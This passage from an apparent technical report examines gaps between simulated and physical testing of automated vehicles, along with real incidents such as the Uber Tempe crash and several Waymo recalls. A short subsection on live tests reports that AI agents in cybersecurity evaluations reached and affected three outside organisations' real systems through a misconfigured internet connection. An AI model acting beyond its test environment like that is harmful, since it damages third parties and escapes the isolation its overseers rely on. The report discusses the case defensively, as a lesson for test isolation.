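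Two errors in a simulator can also cancel each other out. If the simulated car detects pedestrians later than the real car but brakes harder, the simulator may give the right test result at one speed and the wrong one at another.

### False confidence and false alarms

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the reality gap can mislead a tester. A simulator creates false confidence if it fails to expose a failure that occurs in the physical system. It creates a false alarm if it reports a failure that does not recur there. They recommend reporting all four combinations of simulated and physical verdicts, as in this invented set of 100 scenarios:

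| | Physical pass | Physical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass | 80 | 4 |
| Simulated failure | 6 | 10 |

The simulator and the physical tests agreed in 90 of the 100 scenarios, but the simulator missed 4 of the 14 physical failures (29%), and 6 of the 16 failures it reported were false alarms (38%).

Testers who repeat only the simulated failures on hardware can measure how many were false alarms, but not how many simulated passes would fail physically. The FADE tests on a physical car therefore give a false-alarm share, between 8% and 40% depending on the fault, but no rate of false confidence. To measure that rate, testers would also have to repeat simulated passes on hardware. They would need about 300 randomly chosen physical runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of simulated passes fail physically.

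According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, Fremont and colleagues specified scenarios in a simulator and then ran matching ones with a real vehicle, while Stocco and colleagues compared a small physical car with its digital twin. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite the small-car study and a later study of their own as evidence that simulated failures may transfer only partly to the physical platform.

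Simulated and physical results can disagree because of variation between runs as well as errors in the simulator's models. Some simulators give different outcomes when testers repeat the same run, and physical tests also vary, so one run of each is not enough when results are near a pass/fail threshold. Using several simulators can help find failures, but two simulators can share a modelling error and give the same wrong verdict.

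### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched for studies on the reality gap in automated driving and selected 235 from 4,195 publications. Of the 235 studies, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap and the other 56 only measure it. In total, 222 (94%) include some form of validation or measurement.

The second percentage is weak evidence about physical tests, because a study can, for example, compare simulated images with a public collection of photographs without operating a vehicle. Only 55 studies used a reference for comparison that was real throughout, from the road and traffic to the sensors and vehicle control. Of those, 50 included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware.

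The mapping groups the most relevant metrics into four families, and a study can use more than one:

| Metric family | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor signals and perception outputs | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed and path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration and steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies use metrics from at least two families, nine use at least three, and three use all four. A study can be among the 61 without connecting what a sensor receives to a verdict. Speed and acceleration belong to different families, so a study that compares both counts towards the 61 whether or not it examines a sensor. The mapping's lists show that 14 of the 17 studies that compare accelerations also compare speeds. Images and detections belong to the same family, so comparing both does not by itself place a study among the 61.

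The lists name 74 studies under the eight most common sensor and perception metrics, and only six of these also report a safety outcome. This is a rough count of the studies that measure both, and including studies with less common metrics could raise it.

Measuring both image error and driving outcomes doesn't show that one affects the other. A study may report a pixel error and a collision rate even though unrealistic brakes caused the collisions. To check whether the pixel error matters, a tester has to change only the images and see whether the car's behaviour and the test verdict change. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare this to tracing a fault through a system until it causes a failure. Their data don't show how many studies ran such a test.

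The mapping covers peer-reviewed English publications since 2018 from one database, so it leaves out much industrial work. Localisation received little attention in those publications. Seven studies include it among their targets, but none treats it as the main part of the gap. This leaves little research for judging how realistic simulated tests of false satellite positions are.

### Correcting an imperfect simulator

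A simulator can be useful even if its results are biased, provided they rise and fall with the physical ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite a method called Sim2Val, which uses pairs of simulated and physical tests to improve an estimate of physical performance. It relies on a standard statistical technique, control variates:

**estimate = physical mean + c × (mean of all simulated runs − mean of the paired simulated runs)**

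The factor c depends on how closely the physical results follow the simulated ones. Suppose a car leaves an average of 2.0 metres to the nearest obstacle in 50 physical tests and 2.6 metres in simulations of the same 50 scenarios. Over 10,000 simulated scenarios, the average is 3.0 metres, so the 50 scenarios were harder than average. Setting c = 1 cancels the simulator's constant error of 0.6 metres and gives an estimated physical clearance over all scenarios of 2.0 + (3.0 − 2.6) = 2.4 metres.

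If the paired results have a correlation of 0.9 and there are very many simulated runs, the best choice of c reduces the variance of the estimate to 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of what the same physical tests would give alone. Physical tests alone would need about five times as many runs for the same precision. But the 50 scenarios have to be a random sample of the 10,000, and a correlation measured on fault-free drives may not hold when a camera freezes.

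### Calibrating a lidar twin

Engineers can also improve the simulator by fitting its parameters to measurements from one device. Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues did this in *VisionSIM* (2026) for a commercial lidar that detects single photons. This type of lidar builds a histogram of photon arrival times for each pixel, and the histogram's peak gives the distance.

Many simulators treat a lidar as a perfect range-finder. VisionSIM instead calculates the rate at which photons arrive:

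**photon rate = scene response spread out by the pulse shape + ambient light**

It then draws random photon arrivals from this rate and applies the detector's dead time, a short period after each detection in which the detector can't register another photon. When a very bright object returns many photons, the detector registers the early ones and misses later ones. This effect, called pileup, shifts the peak of the histogram earlier, so the object appears closer than it is.

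The team calibrated the twin by simulating the lidar's raw measurements, comparing them with real captures, and adjusting the parameters step by step to reduce the mismatch. They demonstrated this with the lidar's response to a pulse. For validation, they rebuilt a laboratory scene with a reflective sign. The sign's strong return caused pileup. It also caused glare, in which light bounces between the optics and the detector and produces ghost points.

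Modelling these effects reduced the root-mean-square depth error by about 1.53 metres, or about 10 nanoseconds in the light's round trip. Jungerman and colleagues chose the scene because it provoked both problems, so the improvement would probably be smaller in a scene without bright reflectors. The size of the improvement also does not show how much error remains.

The team compared four other simulated sensors with real ones. For a camera that measures distance from the phase of flickering light, the average phase error was 0.13 radians. The team converts this to 5.3 centimetres at 40 megahertz, but the usual formula gives about 7.8 centimetres. For an event camera, which reports changes in brightness, the simulated and real recordings differed by 1.5% in the number of brightening events and by 5.8% in the number of darkening events. These counts don't show whether the simulated events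 occurred in the right places.

All of this agreement is between sensor signals, which no robot or car acted on. The clearest example of how sensor modelling could affect a driving test is a simulated CARLA drive that the team converted to single-photon lidar. A pedestrian's sideways movement blurred the histograms and caused depth errors of more than 3 metres, so the lidar might not have detected the pedestrian. A simulator with a perfect range-finder would have shown no problem, which would give testers false confidence if the physical lidar behaves as VisionSIM predicts. The team did not repeat this scene with a real pedestrian.

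### Keeping a twin synchronised

A calibrated twin can still drift away from the physical system during a run, for example because a simulated object slides slightly further than the real one. Abou-Chakra, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Real-is-Sim*, correct this drift 60 times a second. Their robot, a Franka arm, pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The process works as follows:

1. Three cameras record the real scene.
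2. The twin renders its own version of the scene and compares it with the camera images.
3. The twin applies small fictitious forces to the simulated block, which push it towards its real position.
4. The trained policy, the program that chooses the arm's movements, receives the twin's state and moves the simulated arm.
5. The real arm copies the joint positions of the simulated one.

The policy therefore operates in the simulator whether or not the real arm is connected. For a purely virtual test, the team disconnects the arm and switches off the corrections. With 20 virtual environments in parallel, testing was five to eight times as fast.

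The team compared virtual and physical success rates for four versions of one policy, saved at different stages of training. Each physical success rate came from 60 trials, three from each of 20 starting positions. The virtual and physical rates could differ, but the four versions ranked in the same order in both. If virtual and physical results were unrelated, the order would match by chance one time in 24.

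This evidence is useful for choosing between versions of a policy, but weaker for estimating how often a version fails. With 60 independent trials, a measured success rate of 57% has a 95% interval from about 44% to 68%. The physical and virtual trials also defined success differently. A physical trial succeeded if the block reached the target, whereas a virtual trial succeeded if the policy's own estimate of its progress exceeded 0.9. A policy that wrongly estimates it has finished would pass the virtual test and fail the physical one.

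Synchronisation fails when the block stays hidden from the cameras for long, or when the cameras' correction conflicts with the simulated physics, for example if the simulated arm touches the block while the real arm passes beside it. Abou-Chakra and colleagues observed more tracking failures when they trained a policy on purely simulated demonstrations that left too little clearance around the block. They advise demonstrators to keep the arm out of the cameras' view and to move slowly during contact, so the policy learns movements that the twin can follow easily.

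The cameras can keep the twin aligned with what the real arm is doing, but not with what the arm would have done if a fault had occurred. When a tester injects a fault only into the twin, the camera corrections have to be off because the twin is meant to diverge from the arm. Close agreement while the corrections are on therefore doesn't show how well the twin predicts the effects of a fault.

### Does calibration on normal data cover faults?

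Calibration on normal data can't distinguish between models that differ only under abnormal conditions. Suppose a simulator assumes that a car's deceleration is 8 metres per second squared multiplied by the brake command, which ranges from 0 to 1. On a wet road, the physical car follows the same rule but can't exceed 5 metres per second squared. In ordinary driving the command stays below 0.4, so the deceleration stays below 3.2 and the simulator fits the recordings perfectly. (The numbers are invented.)

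Now a frozen camera delays the detection of an obstacle, and the car has to brake fully from 14 metres per second with 15 metres left. The simulated car stops after 12.3 metres. The physical car needs 19.6 metres and hits the obstacle at about 24 km/h. The error is in the brake model, and it affects the outcome only because the camera fault forces the car to brake fully. A tester who compared the simulated and real frozen images would find no difference.

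Faults often push a system into such states, with hard braking, strong contact or joints near their limits. The frozen-image trials on the WidowX arm hinted at the problem, because its joints did not always approach their limits as the simulated arm's had. However, the two arms were different models, so the trials did not compare an arm with its own calibrated twin.

A model that includes the mechanism of a fault has a better chance of predicting its effects. VisionSIM represents dead time explicitly, so its twin can predict pileup for objects brighter than those used in calibration. Fitting the twin to more clear-weather captures would not let it predict the effects of fog or heavy rain, because VisionSIM separates the scene from the sensor and so cannot simulate light scattering in the air.

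In a synchronised twin, a sensor fault may also spread to the simulation. If one of the cameras in Real-is-Sim froze, the old image would probably pull the simulated block back towards its earlier position, and the policy would act on the wrong state. Abou-Chakra and colleagues did not test this. When a fault can spread this way, the twin is part of the system under test, so its estimate can't serve as an independent record of the true state.

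Testing directly whether a simulator agrees with physical tests requires injecting the same fault in both. A tester could cover the same part of a simulated and a real camera lens, or delay the same command by the same time, at several levels of severity. If the physical car begins to fail at a delay of 0.3 seconds and the simulated one at 0.5 seconds, the simulated car will pass tests between these values that the physical car may fail. Each type of fault needs its own comparison, because a simulator may predict the effects of delays accurately but not those of glare.

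### What practitioners report

Companies rarely publish such comparisons, but their engineers can describe how they choose between simulated and physical tests. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. Most worked for large vehicle manufacturers, and their experience with automated driving ranged from 2 to 12 years. The interviews averaged about an hour. The researchers grouped the answers into themes, and participants could correct their transcripts.

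Eight of the nine participants described testing in several stages, from models to software, hardware and whole vehicles. Some preferred simulation where possible because physical tests are expensive, slow and potentially dangerous. But one of them, a researcher at a Swedish vehicle manufacturer, explained that software simulation can't expose hardware failures, delays and other physical effects. Participants also considered physical tests necessary when the evidence depends on how sensors behave.

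On perception, the chief engineer of a Chinese manufacturer said that object-level models can often represent traditional rule-based systems, whereas newer learning-based systems depend on large amounts of data from several kinds of sensor. A tester at a German company said it takes a lot of work to fit a vehicle with cameras and recording devices and to get access to its internal signals before testing begins. Without that access, engineers can compare the verdicts of a simulated and a physical test but cannot find where the two tests first differed.

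Song and colleagues list simulation fidelity among the main limits on confidence in test results, along with the choice of scenarios, the difficulty of running and observing tests, and uncertainty about when testing is sufficient. Their interviews with nine people show which problems the interviewees encounter, but not how common those problems are or how often simulated verdicts are wrong. The researchers found seven of the nine through existing contacts and interviewed only one person from each company. The interviewees' accounts may also differ from what their companies do.

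### What regulators and assessors ask for

The European and United Nations rules described earlier both provide for simulated tests. The UN's Economic Commission for Europe gave more specific advice in its 2023 guidelines for validating automated driving systems. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues' summary, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual with physical tests and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios compared.

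If a simulator has been compared with physical tests only in normal driving, a simulated fault test goes beyond the conditions that comparison covered. By that reasoning, a manufacturer that has matched simulated and physical braking on a clear day would need a separate argument, or further physical tests, before using the simulator to predict braking with a frozen camera feed.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for consumers, also combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. Its 2026 protocol permits idealised perception, meaning the simulated car can receive perfect information about its surroundings. Such simulations may be adequate for comparing how cars brake and steer, but they do not show that a car's camera would detect the obstacle, with or without a fault.

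Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that researchers still have to turn such general aims into measurable limits for specific claims. For a braking test, the limit might be an error in stopping distance too small to change any verdict. If the likely error could change the verdict, they suggest treating the result as unresolved and using it to choose the next physical test. For example, the result for the simulated car that stopped one metre short would be unresolved if its stopping distance could be wrong by three metres.

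The evidence can also go out of date. If a manufacturer retrains the perception network, replaces a sensor or updates the simulator, earlier comparisons may still support some claims but not others. For example, a new camera with a longer processing delay would leave the brake measurements valid but require new tests of when the car starts to brake.

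## Failures recorded in deployed systems and live tests

Comparing a simulator with physical tests shows whether it predicts the effects of a chosen fault. Finding out whether that fault occurs in use requires records of real failures, and the most detailed public ones concern automated cars. Few of these failures involved a broken sensor. More often, the car detected what was in front of it, but its software then misinterpreted, lost or mishandled the information.

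### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data, and the timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

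| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
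| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system tracked the woman until the collision and reported no sensor failure. But whenever it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and could no longer determine that she was crossing the road. When it kept a vehicle or bicycle label a little longer, it predicted that she would follow the lane. Its design also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

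These errors used up the time for braking. The software capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, 2.5 seconds before impact the car was about 48 metres from the point of collision and could have stopped within these limits in about 42 metres. By the time the software predicted a collision, only about 22 metres remained.

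The software then delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because a false alarm could otherwise cause violent and needless manoeuvres. After the delay, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors.

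The software wrongly assumed that an object keeps its label long enough to build up a history. A tester might have exposed this by leaving a crossing pedestrian's position correct in the object list and changing only the label every few tenths of a second. This test is inferred from the timeline, as are the tests suggested for the other car failures. The perception error model fitted to Apollo could not have produced this fault, because it never relabels objects. DriveFI injected wrong obstacle classes, but each of its faults set one wrong value rather than a changing series.

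Two later simulations suggest that the collision was avoidable. Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and simulated the crash with a version from September 2018. The new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. But Uber's engineers already knew what had happened, and success in one known case is weak evidence that the software would avoid other pedestrians. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so its simulation didn't test how the system would handle perception errors.

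### A frontal impact mistaken for a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

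Exponent's analysis found that the robotaxi could not have predicted the first collision (Carrier Management, 2024). The car slowed slightly, hit the woman, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped. By then, most of her body except her legs was outside the lidar's view. The software mistook the frontal impact for a side impact, and the car pulled over instead of staying where it was, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries. Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024) reports from the analysis that the software was wrong about the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her, and the car's own position.

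In this case, the car's sensing had a gap and its software misinterpreted the impact. Moving out of traffic may be sensible after a minor side impact, but it is safe only if the car has identified the impact correctly and nobody is underneath. Cruise described the same problem more generally in a recall filing quoted by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to the filing, the collision detection software could make a car pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed still.

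A simulation that ends at the first collision can't reveal whether the car would then drive on with a person under it. A tester could start the simulation at the moment of impact, place a dummy partly under the car and outside the lidar's view, and give the software the wrong impact type. The car would pass only if it stayed where it was.

### Correct detection, wrong response

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, but then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo designs its cars to avoid blocking buses. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, the software classified some cars as being in the bus's way and needing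 to move.

The cars had detected the buses, so a test with obscured cameras would probably have missed the problem. The developers had wrongly assumed that the new prediction method would not disturb the rule about waiting. Replaying earlier school-bus stops with the new release might have revealed the mistake. Recorded traffic suits this case better than it suits a planner that brakes early, because a stopped bus is unlikely to react to the waiting car. But the replay would have to continue until the bus left, since the cars responded correctly at first.

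By 17 November 2025, Waymo had validated a correction and installed it in all affected cars. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the recorded violations had happened after the installation was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026. The later violations may have a different cause, or Waymo's validation may have missed some situations.

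The flooded-road recall is a simpler case of a wrong response. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The assumption seems to have been that slowing down was enough. The car would have passed a test that scored only whether it detected the water, but a closed-loop test with different depths and speed limits could have checked whether it stopped.

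AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes another Waymo car that stopped for an officer directing traffic on 8 May 2026, then moved again too soon. Passing traffic hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo found its software had not fully retained the officer's signal while the officer was out of view.

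The software in this case, like Uber's in Tempe, discarded correct information too soon. A frozen camera causes the opposite problem, in which software keeps acting on information that is no longer correct. Tests should cover both problems, because fixing one could make the other worse. For example, a tester could remove the officer from the object list for several seconds and check that the car waits, then let the officer wave it on and check that it goes. Most of the commercial cars in the traffic-sign experiments already kept signs in memory, but an officer's signal can change while the officer is hidden.

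### Filings that leave the cause open

In other recalls, it is unclear whether perception or the response to it failed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six incidents in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the zones "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

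The two explanations need different tests. A tester can check recognition by varying the signs, cones and lighting. To check priorities, the tester has to combine a correctly detected closure with another hazard, such as a car braking suddenly in the open lane, and a fault injector that only hides cones would not create that combination.

Waymo had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June, but Tiền Phong reports that they entered closed freeway lanes another 11 times in October and early November. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways elsewhere in the US, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Neither report mentions collisions or injuries from these incidents.

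An earlier recall, for collisions with gates and chains, has the same ambiguity. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its cars detected the barriers or how they responded. A test with missing lidar points might have exposed the problem if the cars failed to detect a thin chain, but not if they detected it and judged it harmless.

### Cameras that no longer see well

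The closest match to an injected camera fault comes from the US inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 and extended it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). CBT News reports that the number of crashes under review had risen from four to nine. One person died and another was injured.

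NHTSA is examining whether the system can detect when conditions such as sun glare or fog have made its camera images unreliable. If the software does not recognise the degraded images and the driver receives no adequate warning, the poor image acts as a silent fault. The document opening the analysis does not establish a defect.

Testers could gradually increase simulated glare or fog and record when perception starts to miss objects and when the warning appears. FADE injected similar camera faults but did not count missing warnings. The openpilot experiments did count them, so they come closer to what NHTSA is asking.

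### Live tests assumed to be isolated

The Tempe car was on a live test, and Uber relied on the car's operator to keep a software error from hurting anyone. Testers of software agents often rely on isolation instead, which can also fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that affected the real systems of three outside organisations. The company believed that its test environments had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open.

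Fault injection also assumes that the test environment is isolated from real systems. If an injected error leads a booking agent to make a call that *AgentCheck* has not recorded, and the live tool is connected to the airline's real records, the test could change a real reservation. Before each test, testers can try to reach an outside system from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails. Anthropic lists checking all internet access paths and monitoring logs live among the measures that could have helped.

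### What incident records leave out

Waymo's filings list incidents but not how many opportunities there were for each fault to occur, so testers cannot estimate how often a fault occurs from the filings alone.

| Recall | Vehicles | Events in the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 |
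| Freeway construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries, plus an unstated number of other events |

None of the four filings gives the distance the cars drove or the number of buses, gates, floods or construction zones they encountered. The 12 citations would mean a rate of 0.12% if the cars encountered 10,000 stopped school buses, but 1.2% if they encountered 1,000. Dividing by the number of vehicles does not solve this, because one car may pass several school buses a day and another none. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles. If the fleet has grown in line with the number of vehicles recalled, school-bus incidents could have risen by almost half since December 2025 without any change in the rate per car.

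According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If those drives were independent, one fatal collision would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 drives to one in two million. The number of drives also doesn't show how many pedestrians crossed in front of the cars or how often an operator prevented a collision.

The number of known incidents depends on who looks for them and who reports them. NHTSA opened its first school-bus inquiry after a media report of a single incident. The school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another six, while Waymo's filing listed 12 citations. The counts may cover different periods, and not every violation leads to a citation. In the Tesla inquiry, NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes through mandatory crash reports or the media. Electrek's *Tesla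 is one step away from having to recall FSD* adds that, according to NHTSA, Tesla may be under-reporting related crashes. Companies can also omit crucial facts. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise at first told some regulators only that its car had stopped after hitting the woman, not that it had then dragged her.

Few outsiders can check the logs. Exponent's 86-page analysis was published with redactions, as Koopman (2024) notes in a study based on it. The analysis was part of a report by a law firm whose clients included both Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024). In Waymo's four filings, the field for the cause is blank or marked as not reported, although the school-bus filing explains the cause elsewhere. The Tempe timeline is an exception, with enough detail to turn the failure into a specific fault model.

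Even a complete log records only what the system could detect. Silent data corruption could have occurred in Tempe even though no sensor failures were reported, but the discarded positions explain the wrong predictions without it. When other parts of a car mask a fault, the fault causes no incident and is rarely investigated. The scarcity of hardware faults in these records is therefore weak evidence that such faults are rare.
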